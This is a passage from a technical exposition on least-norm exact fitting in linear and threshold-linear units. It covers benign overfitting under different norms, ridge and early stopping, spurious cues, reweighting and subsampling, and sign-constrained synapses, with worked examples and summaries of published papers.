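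Other norms are harder to analyse because their solutions have no simple formula, and most results have required Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, removed that requirement for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$, including the max norm, though they still assume independent inputs. Their conditions for the Euclidean norm agree with those of Bartlett and colleagues. With a few strong inputs and many equally weak ones, the total variance of the weak inputs must be much smaller than $P$, and $P$ must be much smaller than the number of weak inputs. The example meets both conditions, since the weak inputs have a total variance of 10, $P$ is 100, and there are 10,000 weak inputs.

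The proof depends on the smallest norm of weak-input weights that can fit the errors left over by the strong inputs. With enough weak inputs, this smallest norm is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the errors, whichever norm we minimise. The strong weights then approximately minimise squared error, as in least squares, if fitting the errors contributes more to the total norm than the strong weights do.

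That last condition depends on the norm. The max norm penalises the weak inputs in the example too little, because weights of only about $\pm 0.04$ on all 10,000 of them can fit nearly everything, including the signal. Barzilai and Shamir's approximation gives a strong weight of about 0.04 as well, and an excess risk of about 0.93, compared with 0.013 for the least-norm solution. For optimisers that favour a small max norm, overfitting would be benign only if the nuisance inputs were much weaker.

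The Gaussian assumption matters most for the $\ell_1$ norm. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and true weights with few nonzero entries, the excess risk of the smallest $\ell_1$ solution falls roughly as $s^2/\log(N/P)$. Wang and colleagues proved this in 2022, contrary to an earlier conjecture that the risk would not go to zero. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recovered the rate with a geometric proof that avoids the usual Gaussian comparison theorems but still assumes Gaussian inputs.

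Barzilai and Shamir show that the result can fail when each input takes only two values, plus or minus a constant. With enough such inputs, every combination of signs across the $P$ patterns occurs in some input. The $\ell_1$ norm needed to fit the leftover errors then depends only on the largest of them, so a single noisy response can pull the strong weight far from its true value. For noise chosen to exploit this, the excess risk is at least $\tfrac19 s^2\log P$ with probability at least one fifth, a bound that grows with more data.

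This counterexample needs more than $2P \cdot 2^P$ inputs, which no real dataset has. Barzilai and Shamir also give a less extreme simulation, with 75 patterns and 2,000 inputs that are cosines of one random number. The smallest $\ell_1$ solution again predicts clearly worse than the least-norm and smallest max-norm solutions.

### Exact fitting against ridge regression and early stopping

For isotropic inputs, the best ridge penalty is $\mu = N s^2/r^2$. With the values in the first table, this is a quarter of the number of weights. Another formula of Hastie and colleagues gives the excess risk at this penalty.

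| Weights per pattern, $g$ | Exact fit | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Ridge regression removes the peak and helps most near $N = P$. If the true weights are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, no other method can do better on average, because the ridge solution is then the average of all weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the data. Ridge regression also changes which model size is best. In the earlier case where the unit sees only some of the relevant inputs, ridge regression reaches its lowest risk, 0.66, with about as many inputs as patterns, which is where an exact fit does worst.

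Early stopping is a close substitute for ridge regression, and the earlier result of Wu and colleagues shows that it can do far better when the signal lies mostly along high-variance directions. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent also has an excess risk comparable to ridge regression's, according to *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025).

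In practice nobody knows $r^2$ or $s^2$. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one pattern at a time, fits the rest, and measures the error on the pattern that it removed. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for isotropic inputs, choosing the ridge penalty this way is as good in the limit as knowing the best one. For the least-norm solution there is no need to refit anything, since the error on pattern $k$ when we leave it out is

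$$\frac{(C^{-1}y)_k}{(C^{-1})_{kk}}.$$

In the running example with responses $(1, 1)$, the leave-one-out error is $0.556/2.78 = 0.2$ for each pattern. We can check the second error directly, since fitting the first pattern alone gives the weights $(1, 0, 0)$, which produce a response of 0.8 to the second pattern instead of 1. For responses $(1, -1)$, the leave-one-out errors are 1.8 and $-1.8$. The training fit is exact in both cases, but only in the first is each response predictable from the other pattern.

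In the model with hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues found that a penalty of zero, which gives an exact fit, predicts better than any positive penalty when there are many more inputs than patterns, even with noisy responses. The weak directions already act as a penalty. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, this built-in penalty is 10, while the best penalty for the strong input alone would be 0.25, so adding more would only shrink the strong weight further.

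The built-in penalty can even be so large that the best predictor has to overshoot its training responses. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a unit with one signal direction and $d$ nuisance directions, where the signal has $\gamma$ times the variance of each nuisance direction. The responses contain no noise. The training patterns are idealised: all have the same signal activity and a required response of 1, and their nuisance parts are exactly perpendicular, with squared length $d$. Every row-space predictor that treats the patterns alike is a multiple of their sum. The least-norm solution uses the multiple $1/(d + \gamma P)$, which makes each training response exactly 1. The multiple that predicts best is

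$$\frac{1}{d/\gamma + \gamma P}.$$

With $\gamma = 100$, $d = 50{,}000$ and 15 patterns, the least-norm solution has an excess risk of 0.94, hardly better than always predicting zero. The best multiple of this solution lowers the excess risk to 0.25, but it outputs 25.75 instead of 1 on every training pattern. The least-norm solution needs about 500 patterns to reach the same risk.

Most of each pattern here is nuisance. The least-norm solution relies on nuisance activity unique to each pattern to produce a response of 1, so it gives the signal too little weight. Weights large enough for the signal would make the nuisance part of each training response far too big. This error is much smaller on new inputs because their nuisance activity is different. Any positive ridge penalty would make the least-norm solution worse, because it would shrink weights that are already too small.

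Ranade and Sahai prove that one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate needs at most a logarithmic factor more patterns than the best row-space predictor. Training repeatedly on the same patterns at that learning rate would usually diverge. Exactly perpendicular nuisance parts are a simplification, but Ranade and Sahai report in a companion paper that the effect still occurs when the training patterns and new inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution.

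### Which bias is best?

Suppose now that the unit has to fit the data exactly. For isotropic inputs, every exact solution has the same row-space part and so absorbs the same noise. Exact solutions differ only in their null-space part $z$, which adds

$$\|z - z_{\text{true}}\|^2$$

to the excess risk, where $z_{\text{true}}$ is the null-space part of the true weights. Choosing a bias therefore amounts to guessing $z_{\text{true}}$ from the data. If the true weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the data contain no information about $z_{\text{true}}$. The best guess is zero, which gives the least-norm solution.

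Other assumptions about the true weights lead to other guesses. If we know that every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, and the pattern $(1, 3)$ produces a response of 4 without noise, the weights must be $(1, 1)$. Minimizing the max norm gives these weights, while the least-norm solution is $(0.4, 1.2)$.

Varma and Hassibi generalise this to potentials that are a sum of one convex function per weight. They assume Gaussian inputs and noise, and let $N$ and $P$ grow in a fixed ratio. They derive a lower bound on the error of any exact solution that minimises such a potential, and construct a potential that reaches the bound. The construction works under conditions that require the distribution of a true weight plus Gaussian noise to be log-concave, which rules out, for example, a distribution with two separate peaks. With isotropic inputs and normally distributed true weights, the best potential is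 the squared Euclidean norm, which agrees with the argument above.

The optimal potential depends on the whole distribution of the true weights, which a learner usually doesn't know, so the theory is more useful for judging existing methods than for designing new ones. The theory may also explain why the rankings of potentials differ between experiments. In the ResNet-18 tests where the $\ell_{10}$ potential did best, the $\ell_1$ potential gave sparse weights and did worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Later tests on other models and datasets produced different rankings.

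If the inputs are not isotropic, the least-norm solution may not be the best exact fit, even for normally distributed weights. Errors in weak directions affect predictions less, so an exact fit should absorb the noise there. For such weights, the best exact fit is the one nearest to the best regularised estimate, with each direction weighted by its input variance. The earlier formula for reference weights gives this fit when the cost matrix is the input covariance. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, this fit leaves the strong weight almost unshrunk and has an excess risk of about 0.005, compared with 0.013 for the least-norm solution. According to Varma and Hassibi, Oravkin and Rebeschini found in 2021 that preconditioned gradient descent, with the right preconditioner and starting weights, reaches the best exact fit among those linear in the responses.

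### Exact fits to real images

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports some of the earliest evidence from real data, using least-norm fits to image labels computed with a kernel method. A kernel method replaces each inner product in $C$ with another measure of similarity between two patterns, which is equivalent to giving the linear unit a much larger set of inputs computed from the image.

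On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, solving $Ca = y$ exactly gave an error of 1.2% on new images. The matrix took up 30 gigabytes, and solving the system took less than three minutes on a workstation. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first reduced the error to 0.6%. A penalty on the weights improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels gave an error of 46%. Preprocessing with a convolutional network of 32,000 random filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding a penalty reduced it to 15%.

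These results show that an exact fit with no penalty can predict well in practice, but not that noise is harmless, because the labels in both datasets are mostly correct. When the same researchers replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, deep networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Mallinar and colleagues later called this kind of overfitting "tempered", meaning that fitting the noise makes predictions substantially worse but not useless.

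On MNIST, the wavelet transform halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A small norm alone therefore does not explain good predictions.

Part of the explanation is that the two norms are in different units. Halving every input of a linear unit doubles the norm of its least-norm weights and changes none of its predictions, so a norm means little without the inputs that go with it. But norms can mislead even when the units are the same. For isotropic inputs, Hastie and colleagues give the expected squared length of the least-norm solution as

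$$\|w_*\|^2 \approx \frac{r^2}{g} + \frac{s^2}{g - 1}.$$

The squared length of the weight vector and the excess risk both include the absorbed noise. The squared length also includes the signal that the unit has captured, while the risk includes the signal it has lost, so a long weight vector can mean much noise or much signal. In the first table, raising $g$ from 1.1 to 2 lowers the squared length from 3.41 to 0.75, and the risk falls too. Raising $g$ from 2 to 10 lowers the squared length further, to 0.13, but the risk rises from 0.75 to 0.93.

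### Does a low norm explain good predictions?

According to many explanations, exact fits can predict well because training finds a simple model among all those that fit the data, and simple models generalise. For linear units, "simple" usually means having a low norm. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this explanation draws its credibility from a different result in classical learning theory, which concerns the simplicity of a class of models. If a class is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data, then with enough examples every model in it has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. A low norm is a property of a single model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues say that no theorem connects it to generalisation in the same way.

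When the responses are nearly free of noise, we can apply the classical theory to the class of all weight vectors below some length. But if a unit fits noisy responses exactly, its training error is zero, while its squared error on new noisy responses is at least $s^2$. A guarantee that the two errors are close can't hold for such a unit, even if its excess risk is tiny. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, the two errors differ by about 0.26, and all but 0.013 of that is noise that no weights could predict.

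However, the claim that no theorem exists is too strong if taken literally. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the least-norm solution predicts nearly optimally under stated conditions. For Gaussian inputs, Koehler and colleagues derived risk bounds in 2021 for solutions that minimize any given norm, using a more local version of the classical argument. The classical guarantees hold for any distribution of data, but these theorems make strong assumptions about the inputs. Those assumptions determine whether the solution predicts well. The same least-norm rule gives an excess risk of 0.013 in one case and 2.59 in the other because the data differ.

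A low norm still helps. With 10,000 weak inputs, some exact fits have enormous weights in the null space and predict terribly. The least-norm rule excludes these fits without requiring anyone to identify the weak inputs. But it also excludes good solutions. If the responses contain no noise, the true weights fit exactly and predict perfectly. The rule still excludes them if they have a null-space component, because that component makes them longer than the least-norm solution.

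## When does a preference for small weights mislead a learner?

The least-norm solution depends on the scale of each input, so it can give a large input most of the influence even if that input is a poor predictor. In the earlier example, the unit's only constraint is that the pattern $(1, 3)$ must produce a response of 1. Gradient descent from zero gives it the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$, so the first input supplies 0.1 of the output and the second supplies 0.9. With one pattern, each weight is proportional to its input's activity, and the unit multiplies the two, so each input's share of the output is proportional to the square of its activity.

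Suppose the second input was only a coincidental cue, like the blue background in photographs of boats. If it reverses sign in a new pattern, $(1, -3)$, the output falls from 1 to $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. The weights $(1, 0)$ also fit the training pattern and would still give 1 on the new one, but they are more than three times as long.

If we divide the second input by 3, the pattern becomes $(1, 1)$, the least-norm weights become $(0.5, 0.5)$, and a reversal gives 0. If we instead divide it by 30, a reversal gives 0.98. The inputs carry the same information in all three cases.

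A cue is spurious if it correlates with the right response in the training data but does not determine it. Scaling up the whole solution would not help here, because the cue would still supply 90% of the output. Such scaling did help in Ranade and Sahai's example, and *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) analyses it more generally.

### Rescaling and whitening

With many patterns, variance takes the place of scale. Let $v_k$ be the variance of the inputs along the $k$-th eigenvector of their covariance, and let $o_k$ be the standard deviation of the output that the weights produce from that direction. Then

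$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{o_k^2}{v_k},$$

so output from a high-variance direction needs less weight. Whitening removes this discount by centring the inputs and rescaling them until every direction that varies has variance 1. Standardising, which rescales each input separately, does less, because a group of correlated inputs still forms a high-variance direction.

For an exact fit with fewer patterns than inputs, whitening with the training patterns' own covariance doesn't change the solution, because it only stretches directions within the row space, which contains a single exact solution. To change it, we need a covariance from additional patterns, which don't need labels. If the two inputs above are uncorrelated in those patterns, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, whitening gives the weights $(0.5, 0.167)$, and each input supplies half of the output.

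Whitening has more effect on a maximum-margin classifier, which only has to keep each response on the correct side of a threshold. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study a model with one reliable input, one spurious cue and many noise inputs. They prove that whitening turns the maximum-margin classifier into $X^TC^+y$, the least-norm fit to the labels, when there are more inputs than patterns and the labels are equally common. In one of their simulations, the cue agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is five times as large as the reliable input. For that case, their large-sample formula gives contributions of about 0.97 from the reliable input and 0.02 from the cue, whatever the cue's scale.

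They also trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained deep networks and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier handles worst. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 over standardised ones. On MultiNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences relate and negation words are the cue, whitening made no significant difference. Whitening reduces reliance on every high-variance direction, including useful ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI, and that the task may need it.

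### Correct data that raise the error

Adding a correct, noiseless example can make a linear unit worse. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show this for a case with three inputs. The first training pattern is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the added one is $(1, 1, 0)$.

Let the true weights be $(2, 0, 1)$. The first pattern requires a response of 1, so the least-norm solution is $(0, 0, 1)$. The added pattern requires a response of 2, and the solution becomes $(1, 1, 1)$. The third weight is correct in both solutions, so we can plot only the first two. The true weights are at $(2, 0)$ and the first solution is at the origin. The new constraint is the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, which passes through the true weights. The new solution is the point on that line nearest the origin, $(1, 1)$. This halves the error in the first weight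 but introduces an error in the second, which was correct before.

Whether that matters depends on the new inputs. Suppose they are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the second input has variance 10 while the other two have variance 1. The added example then raises the excess risk from $4 \times 1 = 4$ to $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 10 = 11$. For these true weights, it raises the excess risk whenever the second input has more than three times the variance of the first.

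The distance to the true weights still falls, from 2 to $\sqrt2$. A correct constraint can never increase this distance, because it only removes part of the error and leaves the rest unchanged. For isotropic inputs, squared distance is the excess risk, so correct data are always safe. For other inputs, the removed part may have been cancelling some of the remaining error. Raghunathan and colleagues write the improvement as

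$$a^T\Sigma a + 2\,b^T\Sigma a,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new inputs, $a$ is the part of the true weights that the new data reveal, and $b$ is the part that remains hidden. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, $a = (1, 1, 0)$ and $b = (1, -1, 0)$, so the improvement is $11 - 18 = -7$. The danger disappears if the patterns together span the whole space, or if the one added pattern is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

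The remedy is to choose a point on the line using a better measure of distance. Robust self-training first fits the original data, then uses that fit to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then finds a second fit that satisfies the added constraints and stays close to those labels. The unlabelled inputs supply the covariance that the ordinary norm leaves out. In the example, this means minimising $w_1^2 + 10w_2^2$ on the line, which gives $(1.82, 0.18)$ and an excess risk of only 0.36. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher error on ordinary inputs than the original fit.

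The linear analysis was meant to explain why adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it, lowers accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on normal images and 0.8% on altered ones, while adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. The drop in accuracy on normal images shrank with more training data, as the analysis predicts. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the two accuracies to 91.8% and 58.5%. Accuracy on normal images was still lower than with ordinary training, so the linear guarantee did not carry over in full.

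Adding data also does not usually cause this harm. In the same experiments, training on rotated and shifted images slightly improved accuracy on normal ones. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) studies linear units whose inputs come from a fixed random network. In that setting, adding altered copies of the training data mostly reduced the error from noise, and the rest of the error rose markedly only when the alterations were unrealistically strong.

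### Removing a misleading input

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting a spurious cue can make predictions worse, even when the remaining inputs fully determine the right response.

In their example, three core inputs $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ have true weights $(2, 2, 2)$, and a cue equals $z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training pattern has core inputs $(1, 0, 0)$, so the cue is 1 and the required response is 2. Without the cue, the least-norm weights are $(2, 0, 0)$, with a squared length of 4. With the cue, they are $(1, 0, 0)$ on the core inputs and 1 on the cue, with a squared length of 2.

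Replacing the cue with its formula shows that the second unit acts as if its core weights were $(2, 2, -2)$. The second weight is exactly right, although no training pattern activated that input, but the third is badly wrong. Deleting the cue therefore raises the squared error per unit of variance from 0 to 4 for a group of examples that vary mostly in $z_2$, and lowers it from 16 to 4 for a group that varies mostly in $z_3$.

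A unit that can use a cue $\beta \cdot z$ minimises $u^T(I + \beta\beta^T)^{-1}u$ over its overall core weights $u$, instead of $\|u\|^2$, which reduces the penalty on weights along $\beta$. Whether this helps depends on how $\beta$ compares with the true weights in the directions that the training patterns do not constrain.

Khani and Liang prove that nobody can tell from the cue and the responses alone whether deleting the cue will help, unless one is an exact multiple of the other. Balancing the data so that the cue is unrelated to the response is therefore not enough. In one of their constructions, the cue is 1 in every training and test example, so it carries no information about the response. The least-norm solution still gives it a weight of $\tfrac13$, and the squared error over the two test examples is 1.89, compared with 1 without the cue. Deleting one of two cues can also increase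 reliance on the other. In another example, it raises the weight on the remaining cue from $\tfrac23$ to 1.

Their experiments with small neural networks showed similar effects. One network learned from 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the cue.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
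| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the cue lowered overall accuracy by one point, but accuracy rose by 26 points in one group and fell by 11 in another. In a separate test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, since more training patterns leave fewer directions in weight space unconstrained.

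Self-training helps here too. A model that never sees the cue learns, on unlabelled examples, to match the predictions of one that does. In the linear case it ends up with the core weights $(2, 2, -2)$, so it keeps both the benefits and the errors of the cue, but changing the cue alone no longer affects it. On the photographs, self-training gave 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% for people with earrings only. The second figure rose from 33.3%, although the theory predicts no change.

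### Fewer examples to memorise

Making a model larger can increase its reliance on a spurious cue. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the larger weights needed to memorise exceptions. A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off.

In one example, a learner sees 10,000 patterns, each labeled $+1$ or $-1$. One input, the core input, equals the label plus noise of variance 1, so its sign matches the label 84% of the time. Another input, the cue, equals the label in 9,500 majority patterns and the opposite of the label in 500 minority patterns. A huge number of other inputs carry only noise. Across these inputs, each pattern's noise vector has a squared length of 1,000 and is perpendicular to every other pattern's noise vector.

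The unit can memorise a pattern by using the pattern's noise. Adding $r/1000$ times that noise to the weights changes the response to the pattern by $r$, affects no other pattern, and adds $r^2/1000$ to the weights' squared length. Every fit in the table is exact on the training data, and the last row is the least-norm solution.

| Inputs used, besides noise | Squared length | New majority errors | New minority errors |
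|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 5.24 | 16% | 16% |
| Cue only | 2.64 | 0% | 100% |
| Core and cue | 2.13 | about 0% | 99% |

A unit that relies on the core input has to correct nearly every pattern a little, because that input is noisy, while a unit that relies on the cue makes large corrections to just 500 patterns. Relying on the cue needs less weight, so the least-norm solution gives the cue a weight of 0.66 and the core input 0.19.

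Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for the maximum-margin classifier. They assume that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in the majority, the cue is nearly noiseless and the core input is noisy. With enough noise inputs, the classifier's error on the worst group is then at least two thirds. Without noise inputs, a classifier that gives the groups equal weight in training can keep that error below a quarter. Because the proportions are so extreme, the theorem shows that the effect is possible but doesn't estimate its usual size.

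The experiments used less extreme data. A small image network, trained to recognise blond hair with gender as the cue, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. That error rose above 60% as the network grew wide enough to fit every training example, even though the average error fell. In simulations, larger models did not increase worst-group error if the groups were balanced or if the cue was much noisier than the core input.

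Two later papers study memorisation in deep networks. *FairDropout* (2025) finds that a network's answer changes after fewer neurons are switched off for a minority example than for a majority one, and that switching off the neurons most critical to minority examples has less effect on the rest of their group. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also reports that networks fit minority examples by memorising them in particular parts of the model. Both results support the account of how networks fit the exceptions, but neither shows that a preference for small weights is the cause.

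### Reweighting and subsampling

A common way to protect a minority is to multiply its training loss by a larger factor. This has no effect on an exact fit, since a loss of zero stays zero whatever the factor. With logistic loss, weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

Subsampling does work, because it makes the cue uninformative. If we keep only 500 majority patterns in the example, the cue agrees with the label half the time. The least-norm solution then gives it almost no weight, and the error is about 16% in both groups. However, the average error on data with the original proportions rises from 5% to 16%. On the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, both lower than those of the small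 network trained on all the data with reweighting. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), later work on pretrained models also found that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can produce much more robust models than using a large imbalanced one.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that reweighting fails because of the shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. Logistic loss falls off exponentially, so the patterns closest to the decision boundary eventually outweigh any fixed reweighting factor. With a loss that falls off as a power of the response, gradient descent converges to a direction that depends on the factors. In their linear model of imbalanced classes, a factor equal to the cube of the imbalance makes the error vanish with enough data, while the error of the maximum-margin classifier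 stays at or above one eighth. In tests with neural networks, their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by up to 9% in accuracy.

Another option is to keep the exact fit and change the required responses. In the example, requiring a response of magnitude 7.6 instead of 1 from every minority pattern, with the sign of its label, brings the cue's weight to zero. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error of such fits. Larger minority targets improve accuracy on the minority but lower average accuracy, and beyond some point accuracy is worse on the majority than on the minority.

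Reweighting also works when the model can't fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer, often with somewhat more examples than weights. For squared error and two Gaussian classes, it derives the factor by which to upweight the rare class so that both classes have the same error. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per weight, this factor is 7, whereas the usual choice, the ratio of class sizes, is 4. Subsampling does worse because it discards useful data. When each class's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error of 5.5% with the best factor and 9.1% with subsampling. But once there are at least twice as many weights as examples in the rare class, no factor can equalise the errors.

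### Explicit penalties

Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the squared length of the weights lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models but raised average error. A penalty that prevents an exact fit leaves some loss on the minority examples, so reweighting has an effect again.

Without reweighting, a penalty can increase reliance on a cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) considers responses that depend linearly on core inputs alone, plus noise. With more patterns than weights, ordinary least squares gives the cue no weight on average, because the core inputs already explain everything except the noise. A ridge penalty changes this if the cue has a larger scale than the core inputs. The table shows an example with one core input, which has variance 1 and equals the required response, and a cue with a standard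 deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.8 with the core input. The squared error here is averaged over a very large sample, not summed. Each contribution is the weight times the input's standard deviation.

| Penalty | Contribution of core input | Contribution of cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, reliance on the cue first rises, because the cue can produce the same output with less weight, and then falls, because the penalty suppresses all output. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under conditions that include having many more patterns than inputs, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set lies where reliance on the cue is still rising. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore favours some use of the cue.

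They also show why a large model can rely on a cue without any explicit penalty. If a wide layer of fixed random nonlinear units sits between the inputs and the trained weights, the least-norm fit makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive penalty. This built-in penalty grows with the nonlinearity of the units. In their experiments, networks with two trained layers also kept using the cue when the explicit penalty was close to zero, although the proof does not cover such networks. Partly whitening the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks reduced reliance on the backgrounds but raised the error on test photographs where they were still informative.

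## What changes for units with a threshold, and do the predictions hold in real neurons?

A linear unit can respond with any number, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. The simplest model that rules out negative rates is the threshold-linear unit, which outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call the same function a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. We call the weighted sum the unit's drive.

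We can still work out the drive exactly from a positive response. When the response is zero, we know only that the drive was zero or less, so a constraint that requires a response of zero becomes an inequality.

Biswas and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that has two inputs. It must respond with 1 to the pattern $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and with 0 to $(\tfrac45, \tfrac35)$. For a linear unit these are two equations in two unknowns, with the single solution $(-\tfrac67, \tfrac87)$. For a threshold-linear unit, the active pattern still requires $w_2 = w_1 + 2$, but the silent one now requires only $\tfrac45 w_1 + \tfrac35 w_2 \le 0$, which means $w_1 \le -\tfrac67$. The solutions form a ray that starts at the linear solution:

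$$w = (-1 - s,\ 1 - s), \qquad s \ge -\tfrac17.$$

The squared length along the ray is $2 + 2s^2$, so the least-norm solution is $(-1, 1)$, where $s = 0$. With these weights, the drive for the silent pattern is $-0.2$, which the threshold turns into zero. The solution with the fewest nonzero weights is $(-2, 0)$.

Biswas and Fitzgerald call such a direction semi-constrained, because the weights can move freely along it one way but not the other. With $P$ independent patterns, each silent response adds one semi-constrained direction to the $N - P$ free directions.

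Measurement noise can also enlarge the set of solutions. Suppose the recorded response to $(\tfrac45, \tfrac35)$ was 0.05 instead of 0. If this value is exact, there is again only one solution, about $(-0.82, 1.18)$. But if the recording could be off by 0.05, the true response may have been zero, which would allow the whole ray of solutions. Biswas and Fitzgerald found that the set of acceptable weights can change shape abruptly like this as the allowed error grows.

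### Which silent patterns affect the solution?

Finding the shortest weights now means solving

$$\text{minimise } \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} w \cdot x^{(k)} = y_k & \text{if } y_k > 0, \\ w \cdot x^{(k)} \le 0 & \text{if } y_k = 0. \end{cases}$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution has no single formula like $X^TC^{-1}y$, but standard software finds it reliably because the objective is bowl-shaped and the allowed weights form a convex set.

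At the solution, some silent patterns have a drive of exactly zero and the rest have a negative drive. An inequality binds if removing it would allow a shorter weight vector. A silent pattern whose inequality binds acts like a constraint on a linear unit with a required response of 0, and we can ignore the other silent patterns. Once we know which inequalities bind, the least-norm formula gives the weights.

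With one silent pattern, we can tell whether its inequality binds by fitting the positive responses alone and checking the silent pattern's drive. In the running example, $(1, 0, 0)$ must give 1 and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ must give 0. The shortest weights that fit the active pattern are $(1, 0, 0)$, which give the silent pattern a drive of 0.8. A silent pattern's drive can't be positive, so the inequality binds, and the solution is the same as for a linear unit, $(1, -\tfrac43, 0)$, with a squared length of 2.78. If the silent pattern is $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$ instead, the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ give it a drive of $-0.8$, so they already solve the problem, with a squared length of 1. A linear unit would need $(1, \tfrac43, 0)$, with a squared length of 2.78, to raise the response from $-0.8$ to 0.

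With one active and one silent pattern, the threshold reduces the norm of the weights only when the two patterns have a negative overlap. If all the patterns are perpendicular, the threshold doesn't change the least-norm solution, because the least-norm weights that fit the active patterns already give every silent pattern a drive of zero.

With many silent patterns, whether one binds can depend on the others. Trying every combination would mean solving $2^S$ linear problems for $S$ silent patterns, or more than a million for 20. But we can check a guess about which patterns bind by using the pattern coefficients and drives. Every binding pattern must have a coefficient of zero or less, because a positive coefficient means that the equality is holding the drive up to zero and the weights could be shorter if the drive fell. Every other silent pattern must have a drive of zero or less. In the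 case above where the inequality binds, the silent pattern's coefficient is $-2.22$.

Biswas and colleagues also give a geometric method that avoids the full search. It follows a straight line from a point that satisfies all the constraints to the point where the expanding sphere of weights first meets all the positive responses, updating the list of binding patterns one pattern at a time. In simulations with up to 300 inputs, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network, and the final weights differed from those of a standard solver by an angle of about 0.01 degrees. The standard solver was faster for large networks. A cruder method treats a silent pattern as binding whenever the fit to the active patterns gives it a positive drive. It estimated the smallest norm to within a few percent on average, but its weights typically pointed about 10 degrees from the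 correct direction.

The same program can handle synapses whose sign is known in advance. Most neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, so a modeller may know that a particular weight can't be positive. This constraint is also an inequality, equivalent to adding a silent pattern in which only that input is active.

In *Optimal Learning with Excitatory and Inhibitory synapses*, Ingrosso (2020) shows that a linear unit with an adjustable constant input can fit about as many random patterns as it has weights, but only half as many if every weight has a prescribed sign, whatever the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory inputs. Half of the optimal weights are then exactly zero, because the sign constraints stop them from crossing zero. Models with only excitatory weights also predict many silent synapses, and Ingrosso notes that this agrees with measurements of the inputs to Purkinje cells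 in the cerebellum.

### Critical norms

A neuroscientist may prefer to assume only that a neuron's weight vector has limited length, since strong synapses use energy and space. This is weaker than assuming that the vector is the shortest possible, but some conclusions still hold for every solution within the limit.

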